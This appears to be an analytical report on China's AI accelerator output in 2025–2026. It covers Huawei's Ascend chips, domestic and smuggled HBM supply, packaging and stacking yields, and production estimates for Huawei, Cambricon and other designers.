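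These estimates imply a size for the smuggling trade. Making 80,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes of memory each takes 9.6 million gigabytes, allowing for packaging losses. If that is 80% of the smuggled total, the total is 12 million gigabytes, worth $180 million. The same calculation for 2025 gives 30 million gigabytes, worth $450 million. Even the 2025 total is only about a seventh of the stockpile China had built up by the end of 2024.

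Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative", with good reason. Either company's revenue can rise because it sells more of other products or because memory prices rise everywhere, as they did for much of this period. The method also misses any smuggling that doesn't pass through these two companies.

The price per gigabyte matters just as much. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of an HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). At Epoch AI's $15 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack would cost $360, which fits the old price. A price of $4,000 works out to $167 per gigabyte for a 24-gigabyte stack and $111 per gigabyte for a 36-gigabyte one. If the two companies had charged these prices throughout 2026, revenue of $180 million would represent memory for only 7,000 to 11,000 950DTs. The best figure is probably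 between that range and the number implied by $15 per gigabyte, because prices rose during the year and a large supplier is likely to charge less than a street broker.

Direct evidence of quantities is missing. The Information's sources said that smuggling continues but could not establish its full extent. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, noted that the account relied heavily on anonymous dealers and included no shipment volumes or seizures. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues also believed that some Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM3, but they gave no quantity. They argued that the worldwide shortage makes the big memory makers less willing to risk a violation, since they can legally sell everything they make.

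The high price alone doesn't make smuggled memory unaffordable. Huawei now charges more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Four stacks at $4,000 each, plus packaging losses, cost $20,000 per finished card. That is more than half the card's price, but leaves about $17,000 for everything else.

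Doing this on the scale of the old stockpile would be much harder. To make 430,000 950DTs entirely from smuggled memory, Huawei would need about 2.2 million stacks, which would cost $8.6 billion at today's price. That is almost 50 times the trade that Epoch AI's estimate implies for 2026. Purchases that large would probably push the price up further and would be hard to hide from Samsung, SK Hynix and the US government. Many smuggled stacks are also damaged on the way, so Huawei couldn't use all the stacks it paid for.

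### Signs that the stocks are running out

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies within nine months of September 2025, or by about June 2026. Estimates of when stocks of foreign HBM would run out range from the end of 2025 to some time in 2026.

Events in the second half of 2026 fit these dates. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% over about two months that summer, and Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, according to China Economic Review. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices. By November, Huawei was asking some customers to find their own memory and had told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory stacks, Stan writes. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it had plenty of suitable memory in storage.

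These signs concern the faster memory that the new chips need. Huawei could still have a million HBM2E stacks and face the same shortage for the 950DT and 960DT. The signs also coincide with a worldwide shortage that would have raised HBM prices anyway. The evidence for a shortage of HBM3 and HBM3E is strong, but nobody outside Huawei seems to know how much of the old HBM2E stockpile is left.

It is also unclear who made the memory in the 950DT. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. CXMT's early production could account for small numbers of chips, and smuggled stacks could account for some too. A teardown like the one of the 910C would help settle this.

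### How much of the growth was domestic?

Huawei's output grew 59% between 2024 and 2025, by Patel and colleagues' figures, but very little of that growth relied on Chinese memory. CXMT reached 5,000 HBM wafers a month only at the end of 2025. Even if it had kept up that rate throughout the period, with its 2026 yields, it would have made enough memory for about 140,000 910Cs, less than a fifth of what Huawei's 2025 output required.

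Patel and colleagues make a similar point about the processors, writing that output in 2024 and 2025 would have been "much lower" without the TSMC dies. The figures for those two years show that Huawei could design a chip that customers would use, and that Chinese assembly firms could package around 800,000 a year. But they are far too high to use as a measure of what Chinese factories could sustain, or of how readily those factories respond to price.

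The same problem affects the figures for 2026, though less severely. About a third of the 1.5 million units that Epoch AI expects from Huawei contain stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Their share of computing power is higher because the 910C, which uses this memory, is faster than the 950. A CloudMatrix system of 384 910Cs delivers 300 petaflops, so each chip equals about 0.79 of an H100, compared with 0.5 for the 950. Measured by computing power, about 43% of Huawei's output for the year depends on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

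Huawei has to replace the 910Cs it makes from old stock before its total output can grow. If CXMT's overall HBM yield stays at 25% and Huawei gets 70% of the memory, as Epoch AI assumes for 2027, Huawei will have enough for about 840,000 950DTs, up from 255,000 in 2026. The extra 585,000 units outnumber the 430,000 910Cs that the old stock supports in 2026, but they provide only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 340,000 for the 910Cs. An overall yield of 40% would raise the gain to about 550,000 H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output of chips with HBM could grow or shrink in 2027 depending on the yields CXMT achieves early that year.

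## Can chip design and packaging get round the shortages?

Huawei can also design chips that need less of whatever is scarce. For the Ascend 950, it shrank the processor dies, which saves SMIC wafers, and gave one version slower memory, which saves HBM.

### What the Ascend 950 saves

The table compares the two versions of the 950 with the older 910C. The specifications come from Epoch AI, and the chips-per-wafer figures are based on its example defect density.

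| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | 1,330 mm² | 800 mm² | 800 mm² |
| Chips per SMIC wafer | 7 | 25 | 25 |
| Peak speed, in H100s | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM | 128 GB of slower memory | 96 or 144 GB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

Huawei's smaller dies more than double the computing power it gets from a wafer, from 5.5 H100-equivalents to 12.5 before packaging losses. Nearly all of this gain comes from better yield, because the silicon needed per H100-equivalent has fallen by only 5%.

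Even the 96 GB version of the 950DT needs 192 GB of HBM for each H100-equivalent, compared with 162 GB for the 910C, because the chip is weaker. But it gets more bandwidth from its memory, using 24 GB of HBM for each terabyte per second, compared with 40 GB for the 910C, which has older and slower stacks.

The 950PR would save many more memory wafers if it uses ordinary memory, as Epoch AI thinks it does. A CXMT wafer yields more than three times as much ordinary memory as HBM, so one wafer would supply about seven finished 950PRs, compared with three 950DTs. The 750,000 950PRs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would use only about 3% of CXMT's wafers.

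Huawei is selling a weaker 950PR than it announced. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* lists it with 112 GB of memory and 1.56 petaflops at 4-bit precision, down from the 128 GB and 2 petaflops on the roadmap. Low yield could explain both reductions, since Huawei can sell more chips if it switches off faulty cores and an eighth of the memory. At 1.56 petaflops, a 950PR is equivalent to about 0.39 of an H100.

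### Reading a prompt and writing the answer

A language model reads the prompt in a stage called prefill and writes the answer in a stage called decode. In prefill, the chip processes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. In decode, it uses each fetched weight for only one token.

A hypothetical model with 50 billion one-byte weights needs about two operations per weight to process a token, so a 4,000-token prompt takes 400 trillion operations. Either version of the 950 can do 1,000 trillion a second at its peak and would finish in 0.4 seconds. Fetching the weights takes only 0.03 seconds on the 950PR and 0.01 on the 950DT, so the faster memory makes almost no difference at this stage. It makes a large difference in decode, when the chip has to fetch the weights again for each token. The 950PR can fetch the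 50 GB of weights 32 times a second, which limits it to 32 tokens a second, and the 950DT can reach 80.

Measurements on real chips also show that decode needs more memory bandwidth than prefill. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an Nvidia A100 left about 97% of its HBM bandwidth idle while reading a 4,000-token prompt. Four much cheaper cards with graphics memory together read prompts of up to that length about a third faster than one A100. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) also finds that prefill reaches peak bandwidth only briefly, while decode stays near it throughout. *FlexNPU* (2026) reports that on Ascend chips, using more of the computing cores soon stops helping decode because the memory can't keep up. More silicon from SMIC therefore can't substitute for HBM during decode.

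However, *MemExplorer* (2026) points out that prefill can also need high bandwidth when its intermediate results don't fit in the processor's own memory. The 950PR may then lose more speed on long prompts than the simple calculation suggests.

Using 950PRs to read prompts could save HBM by letting each 950DT serve more requests. Suppose a server writes 32 answers at once, so that they share each fetch of the weights. The chip also has to read about 1 GB of stored results from each request's earlier tokens. In total, it reads 82 GB to add one token to every answer. A 500-token answer then takes 0.32 seconds of a 950DT's time, and reading the prompt takes another 0.4 seconds, so one 950DT serves 1.4 requests a second. If 950PRs read the prompts instead, it would serve 3.1 requests a second.

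That takes 1.25 950PRs for each 950DT. Any further 950PRs would have to write answers too, and each could handle only 0.8 requests a second. The slower 950PR is therefore a good substitute for chips with HBM up to a point that depends on the mix of work. Epoch AI estimates equal numbers of 950PRs and Ascends with HBM for 2026, which is close to the right ratio in this example.

Wei and colleagues turned off prefix caching, which lets a server skip any part of a prompt it has already read, so customers who use it may need fewer 950PRs than this. But in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expects AI agents to keep making prompts longer, which would increase the number needed. Huawei recommends the 950DT for training, so the 950PR is of little use to a company that mainly wants to train models.

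Splitting the stages between chips also requires moving the stored results from one chip to the other. Wei and colleagues estimate that a simple transfer would add 10% to 15% to the prefill time, but they avoided most of this delay by sending each layer's results while the chip worked on the next layer.

### What is Huawei's own memory?

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0. Xu said both are HBM that Huawei designed itself, and that HiBL is a low-cost type that is more cost-effective than HBM3E. Huawei has not disclosed how it makes either, according to TrendForce.

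Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM in the usual sense. The 950PR went into mass production when CXMT had very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. A purported photo of the chip also shows what look like memory modules that sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that CXMT may instead have designed a custom memory that follows no standard.

The specifications don't settle the question. Four of the older HBM stacks used in the 910C would match the 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, but they would hold only 64 GB, half of what Huawei announced. Using four or more HBM stacks in a product meant to save money would make little sense during a shortage. Epoch AI's explanation is therefore the most likely, although it is based on a photo of uncertain origin and on what CXMT could supply at the time.

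Huawei will present another memory design on 16 February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip design conference. The paper's title, reported in Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026), describes a custom HBM with 64 channels, 4,096 data pins, built-in memory controllers and five bonded layers. The design has twice as many data pins as HBM4, according to 王 (2026) in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*.

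More pins could help a company that can't make fast memory, because bandwidth is the number of pins multiplied by the speed of each. With 4,096 pins, a stack needs only 2 gigabits per second per pin to move 1 terabyte per second, which is probably what each of the 950DT's four stacks supplies. Samsung's HBM4E, which will appear at the same conference, runs at 17 gigabits per second per pin. The title of Huawei's paper doesn't give a speed, so the bandwidth could be much higher than 1 terabyte per second or quite modest.

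It may be harder to manufacture than to design. Huawei's method joins whole wafers before cutting them up, so the maker can't discard bad dies before stacking, as it can with ordinary HBM. If all five layers were as poor as CXMT's HBM3 wafers, on which about 35% of the dies work, only one stack in 190 would have no bad dies. If 90% of the dies in each layer worked, 59% of stacks would have none. Spare circuits can rescue some stacks with bad dies, but the method suits a mature process better than a new one.

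The leading memory makers have put off hybrid bonding. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* explains that a higher limit on HBM thickness lets them build 16-layer stacks with ordinary solder bumps. SK Hynix now plans to adopt hybrid bonding with HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

王 writes that it's also unclear whether the new design is related to HiBL or HiZQ. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) adds that the Bloomberg report on the design did not establish how close it is to commercial production. For now the design is evidence of research, so a forecast of Huawei's 2027 output shouldn't include memory from it.

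### Packaging as a third limit

An assembly firm with enough dies and memory still has to join them without ruining any. A 910C has two dies and eight memory stacks. If every part is equally risky and failures are independent, Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80% means that each part is attached successfully 97.8% of the time. The table applies the same per-part rate to other chips.

| Chip | Processor dies | HBM stacks | Packages that work |
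|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 2 | 4 | 87% |
| 910C | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| 960DT | 4 | 8 | 77% |
| 970 | 7 | 12 | 65% |

The last two rows are guesses, because Huawei hasn't published how many parts these chips will have. The 960DT row assumes that doubling the 950's performance takes twice the silicon. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT 288 GB of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second, which matches eight twelve-layer stacks of fast HBM3E. The Ascend 970 has to double performance again on a process that is only about 20% denser. Better circuits or higher clock speeds could reduce the number of dies, but Epoch AI describes Huawei's plans for the next few years as largely a packaging roadmap.

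The 960DT also undoes some of the 950's savings, because it will have three times as much HBM as the 96 GB version of the 950DT but only twice the computing power. Huawei also plans to launch a 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960PR uses slower memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei can keep dividing the work between two kinds of chip.

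Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 90% would produce 12.5% more finished chips from the same dies and memory. If CXMT processes 30,000 HBM wafers a month, this would give Huawei and its rivals the equivalent of 3,750 extra wafers of memory a month.

Packaging is probably not the binding constraint in 2026, although nobody seems to have published how many AI packages Chinese assembly firms can make. Huawei can't use TSMC's CoWoS lines, which package Nvidia's chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* points out. But Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. These firms or their competitors packaged about 800,000 Ascends in 2025. Huawei has also asked customers to find their own memory, which would be pointless if its assemblers had no spare capacity.

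Packaging could become a bottleneck as packages grow. Even the world's leading packaging firms are struggling with the size of interposers and the heat of the largest AI chips, according to Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*. The 950PR may ease the pressure on packaging capacity, since memory that sits far from the processor may not need space on an interposer.

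As with HBM, China can still import most of the tools. Epoch AI's list of uncontrolled equipment includes the machines that align and bond whole wafers, mainly from EV Group of Austria. It also includes the machines that inspect the bonds, even those from the US company KLA. Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. The controls on tools for vertical connections will matter more if Huawei stacks more than two layers of processor circuits.

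### LogicFolding and the yield of stacked dies

Huawei's long-term answer to its lack of EUV machines is to stack processor circuits, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. The technique splits a circuit across two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, so signals travel a few micrometres vertically instead of hundreds of micrometres across a die.

*Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (Tingbo He, 2026) describes the first product, a phone chip called the Kirin 2026. It has 50 million vertical connections, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, and 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous chip. By Huawei's own measurements, the chip's AI processor uses 66% less power than its predecessor for the same work. Shorter wires account for some of the saving, but most of it comes from using the extra transistors to run more circuits in parallel at a lower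 speed and voltage.

However, the density figure is based on the area of the stack seen from above, and each stack uses two pieces of silicon. If both layers cover the whole chip, a square millimetre of silicon holds only 119 million transistors, fewer than before. LogicFolding saves space in the package but uses more wafers per transistor, so it would make a wafer shortage worse.

Yield is a bigger problem for large chips. A stack fails if either layer has a fatal defect, so it has the same yield as a flat die with the combined area of both layers. The table uses Epoch AI's example of 0.26 defects per square centimetre, then a much better rate of 0.10. The table doesn't include damage from bonding.

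| Area of each layer | Working stacks at 0.26 defects | Working stacks at 0.10 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 49% | 76% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950 die) | 12% | 45% |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 2% | 20% |

Folding an existing 400 mm² die into two layers of 200 mm² would avoid the extra loss, since the total area stays the same. But the chip would have no more transistors than before, so any gain would have to come from shorter wires. To increase the computing power in each stack, Huawei has to add silicon and accept a lower yield.

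Huawei could test the dies first and bond only the good ones. At the higher defect rate, it would then lose far fewer good dies from being bonded to defective ones. But placing individual dies is less precise than bonding whole wafers. Tingbo He writes that the machines that place them still have errors of around a micrometre, too large for connections 1.5 micrometres apart or closer.

Heat also gets harder to manage. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, whereas an Ascend draws hundreds. The Kirin's power savings apply when it does the same work as its predecessor. At full speed the folded AI processor does 141% more work but also produces more heat per square millimetre than the flat one. Data centre operators want to run accelerators hard, so the full-speed result is more relevant to Ascend. Huawei is also working on the related problem of power supply, and another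 of its ISSCC papers describes a stacked voltage regulator that saves 59 watts in an AI processor system, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026).

Huawei plans to refine LogicFolding on several generations of phone chips before using it in the Ascend 990 in 2030, so LogicFolding can't relieve the current shortages. In the 2030s, Huawei may gain more from bonding memory directly onto the processor. Memory beside a processor connects through the edges of the die, and doubling a die's width doubles the length of its edges but quadruples its area. Connections across the whole face of the die would let bandwidth grow as fast as computing power.

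### Thousands of weaker chips

Huawei's other approach is to connect far more chips than Nvidia does. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to join up to 8,192 950DTs into one machine, and Huawei plans to link these machines into clusters of more than 500,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips in a rack.

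A larger machine can run larger models and spread the work across more chips, but it doesn't reduce the wafers or memory needed for each chip. Xu claimed that Huawei's SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack and 15 times the memory. By these figures, Huawei uses 2.2 times as much memory as Nvidia for the same computing power. Matching the computing power of one Nvidia rack would take about 1,220 950DTs in 19 cabinets, plus about five more cabinets of communications equipment.

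The largest planned clusters would use all the memory Huawei can get. The domestic HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to get in 2026 would be enough for only 160,000 of the 144 GB 950DTs. At that rate, filling one 500,000-chip cluster with them would take about three years of supply.

The links also have drawbacks. Nvidia's network lets all the chips in a rack communicate with each other at full speed simultaneously. Epoch AI says Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in groups of 64, then 1,024, with shared links between the groups. Congestion on these links can delay messages between distant chips. The system also needs more switches and optical modules, which use power and fail more often than a single rack would.

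Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many specialised parts, suit this arrangement. Spreading the parts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small.

### Can software narrow the gap?

Huawei argues that foreign companies may make better chips but can't build a system like its own (Sun, 2025). Better networks and software could raise computing output without more wafers or memory. For example, if better software raised the speed customers get from 25% to 35% of a chip's peak, the same chips would do 40% more work.

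Gains of this kind are plausible. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which changing the software made the same Nvidia system almost five times as fast. Huawei has opened much of CANN, its programming software, to outside developers, and the 950 supports a programming style that Nvidia's customers already use. Chinese AI companies have a strong reason to improve the software because they can't get enough Nvidia chips.

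According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Huawei's performance claims for the SuperPoD are hard to check. Xu said it would train models 17 times as fast as the older system of 384 910Cs. It has 21 times as many chips, so each 950 would do about 80% as much work as a 910C, with only about 63% of the peak speed. That would be an improvement in efficiency, but some of the gain could come from the 950's support for less precise arithmetic, which the 910C lacks.

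Huawei publishes how fast each chip can send data into the network, but not how much the network can carry when distant chips all communicate at once. Independent tests that measured the speed and power use of a full SuperPoD running a named model would be much more informative. Such tests may take a while, because the first cluster of 950DTs started work only in November 2026, at a cost of 1 billion yuan, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Huawei's quoted price of more than 250,000 yuan a card, 1 billion yuan would buy fewer than 4,000 chips, less than half the number in a full SuperPoD.

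## How many accelerators does China make a year?

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI accelerators in 2025, about half of which were Huawei's. Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output centre on 1.5 million units, while 2026 estimates for all of China range from about 2 million to 5 million. Much of that range comes from people counting different things.

### The estimates for Huawei

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. Three months later, Patel and colleagues called a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark" and estimated 805,000. The market research firm IDC has since counted 812,000, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

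A third kind of figure comes from people familiar with Huawei's plans, who spoke to Bloomberg in September 2025 for *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Their totals are in dies, include dies Huawei already had in stock, and allow for expected yields.

| Estimate | Year covered | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2024 | 507,000 units | supplies of dies and memory |
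| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | at most 200,000 units | not published |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 units | supplies of dies and memory |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2025 | up to 1 million dies | Huawei's plans |
| IDC, April 2026 | 2025 | 812,000 units | shipments |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 units | model |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2026 | up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plans |
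| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million units | Huawei's expectation |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million units | supplies of memory |

The Commerce Department's figure is far too low as a total, since IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei Ascend chips in the first half of 2025 alone. The department may have meant only the chips available to outside customers. Huawei told customers early that year that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs, Bloomberg reports, and it set aside about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects.

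Huawei's 2025 plan included 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a newer chip with four, for a total of 700,000 units and 1.6 million dies. The Wall Street Journal reported a figure of 1.5 million units. In Epoch AI's estimate, all 1.5 million have two dies, so they need 3 million dies. Huawei's expected output for 2026 therefore roughly doubled after September 2025, in both units and dies. Its expected output in computing power grew by only about half, because most of the added units are Ascend 950s, which are weaker than the 910C.

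Counting dies and units separately resolves most of one disagreement about 2025 output, because a 910C has two dies and a 910B has one. A million dies would be enough for 300,000 910Cs and 400,000 910Bs, or 700,000 units, which is within 15% of IDC's count. But Patel and colleagues think 653,000 of the year's units were 910Cs, more than twice as many as Huawei planned, and their mix of chips needs 1.46 million dies.

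The true number of 910Cs is probably between 300,000 and 653,000. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had meaningfully improved its output over the summer, so it may have beaten a target it set early in the year. Epoch AI assumes 610,000 910Cs for late 2024 and 2025 together, but that figure may come from SemiAnalysis, which Epoch relies on for other inputs.

### Rebuilding the estimate for 2026

Epoch AI gets to 1.5 million by estimating what memory Huawei could obtain for each of its chips. The table repeats the calculation and converts the result to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares the 950 with the H100 at 8-bit precision, but compares the 910C at 16-bit because it doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic.

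| Chip | Memory | Units | H100s per unit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI's total and the Wall Street Journal's figure both depend on Huawei's forecasts, so their match is weaker evidence than it seems. Half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's plan for the 950PR, which two insiders described to Reuters in March, according to RTHK (2026). The Wall Street Journal's figure is what Huawei expected to ship. If Huawei was too optimistic, both totals are too high.

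Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators from January to June, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That is well above the roughly 300,000 it shipped a year earlier, but only slightly above the 500,000 or so it must have shipped in the second half of 2025. To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship 928,000 from July to December, 62% more than in the first half.

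Some of that rise was planned. Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR in January, and RTHK's sources expected mass production from April and full-scale shipments only in the second half. If few 950PRs shipped before July, most of the first-half units must have been older Ascends, but Epoch AI allows for only 430,000 910Cs in the whole year. Either Huawei had shipped at least 142,000 units of other types by June, or it had more 910Cs than Epoch AI estimates. The extra 910Cs could have been left over from 2025, or made with memory saved that year. If Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs in 2025, it would have saved enough memory for about 175,000 more in 2026.

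Revenue gives a rough check on the number of units. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). The 2025 figure is about $9,200 for each of the 812,000 units. At that average price, $12 billion would buy about 1.3 million units. The forecast covered only orders Huawei had received by the end of April, so later orders could raise it. Higher prices could also raise revenue without adding any chips.

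The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are the least certain part of the estimate. Huawei planned to launch the chip in the fourth quarter, and CXMT seems to have begun mass production of HBM3E only in November. Memory made that late could hardly reach many accelerators by the end of December. If all 240,000 slip into 2027, Huawei's output for 2026 falls to 1.26 million units, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents. If second-half shipments only matched those of the first half, the total would be 1.14 million. A figure between 1.1 and 1.4 million now looks more likely than the estimated 1.5 million.

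The 950PR may also add less computing power than the table suggests. Huawei sells it at a lower speed, which makes each one equal to 0.39 of an H100 and reduces the year's total from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 800,000, even if every unit ships.

### Did computing power grow as fast as units?

The next table compares three years, using unit counts from Patel and colleagues for 2024 and 2025 and from Epoch AI for 2026. It assumes that a 910B has half the speed and half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. The 2024 figures are ranges because some of that year's units may have been 910Cs.

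| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 507,000 | 805,000 | 1.5 million |
| Processor dies | 0.5–0.76 million | 1.46 million | 3.0 million |
| H100-equivalents | 200,000–300,000 | 576,000 | 880,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 0.8–1.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

In 2025 units rose 59%, while computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, doubled or nearly tripled as Huawei moved from the 910B to the 910C. In 2026 units rise 86% and the number of dies slightly more than doubles, but computing power rises only 53% because Huawei is replacing 910Cs with weaker 950s. Bandwidth rises 65%, helped by the 950DT's faster memory.

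The reversal depends on how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2025, which Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis disagree about. If only 300,000 of IDC's 812,000 units were 910Cs and the rest were 910Bs, Huawei's 2025 output was about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching 880,000 in 2026 would double that output, a faster rise than the growth in units. Two analysts could agree on Huawei's unit counts for both years and still disagree by a factor of two about how fast its computing power grew.

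### The forecast that output would fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more memory. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Later estimates are about five times as high.

| Memory in the 2026 units | Forecast of September 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
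|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM in 910Cs | none | 430,000 |
| Smuggled HBM in 950DTs | none | 80,000 |
| Slower memory | none | 750,000 |
| Total | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million |

The slower memory accounts for most of the difference. Patel and colleagues had ruled it out, arguing that it was unsuitable for leading language models trained with reinforcement learning and for serving models at scale. They didn't foresee a chip like the 950PR, which is meant mainly for processing prompts. RTHK's sources said ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR, partly because it works better with software written for Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that it made up most of Huawei's orders for the year by the end of April.

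The forecast also assumed that the foreign stockpile would be gone by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks some was left. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't contradict the forecast, because the forecast explicitly excluded smuggling.

The forecast for Chinese HBM was, if anything, too high. The memory in Epoch AI's 240,000 950DT units, at 96 gigabytes each, would be enough for only 180,000 910Cs, which need 128 gigabytes each. Epoch AI's number could also prove too high if CXMT's memory arrived late. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI takes CXMT's wafer figures from SemiAnalysis.

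Output of accelerators with HBM probably did fall. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 of them, compared with about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, all of which had HBM. Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that Huawei would run short of HBM, but they were wrong that it couldn't sell a chip without HBM.

### Cambricon and the smaller designers

IDC's count for 2025 gives exact shipments for the larger companies and percentages for some others. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* has a fuller list that agrees with it. For the first half of 2026, TechNode gives shares of the whole Chinese market, including Nvidia. Nvidia's 678,000 units were 34% of the total, so the market was about 2 million units and each percentage point was about 20,000.

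| Designer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | – |
| Others | 133,000 | – |

IDC credits each card to the company that designed it, not to the factory that made its dies. The 2025 column therefore includes Ascends with TSMC dies, and would include any other designer's chips from a foreign factory. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year before. T-Head may be growing slowly, since the 140,000 cards it shipped in those six months are barely more than half its 2025 total.

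Cambricon had the most ambitious public target. It aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two best chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. That would be more than four times IDC's count for 2025. Cambricon shipped about 100,000 in the first half, so it would need to ship about 400,000 in the second to reach the target.

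Cambricon's accounts suggest it will fall far short of its target. Revenue in the first half was 5.99 billion yuan, up 108% from a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026), which reports that supply constraints and domestic competition were slowing the company down. That is about 60,000 yuan for each of the first half's 100,000 units. Third-quarter revenue was 3.53 billion yuan, which implies about 59,000 units at the same average revenue per unit. If revenue grows by 13.5% again in the fourth quarter, Cambricon will end the year at around 225,000 units, less than half its target. The real number could be even lower because Cambricon raised prices over the summer, though a shift towards cheaper chips would raise it.

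Cambricon has been buying parts much faster than it sells chips. Its inventory grew from 8.25 billion yuan at the end of June to 11.67 billion at the end of September, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). Over the nine months to September, the short-term notes it owed to suppliers rose from 0.35 billion yuan to 4.97 billion. The newspaper thinks Cambricon is securing its suppliers' capacity on a large scale.

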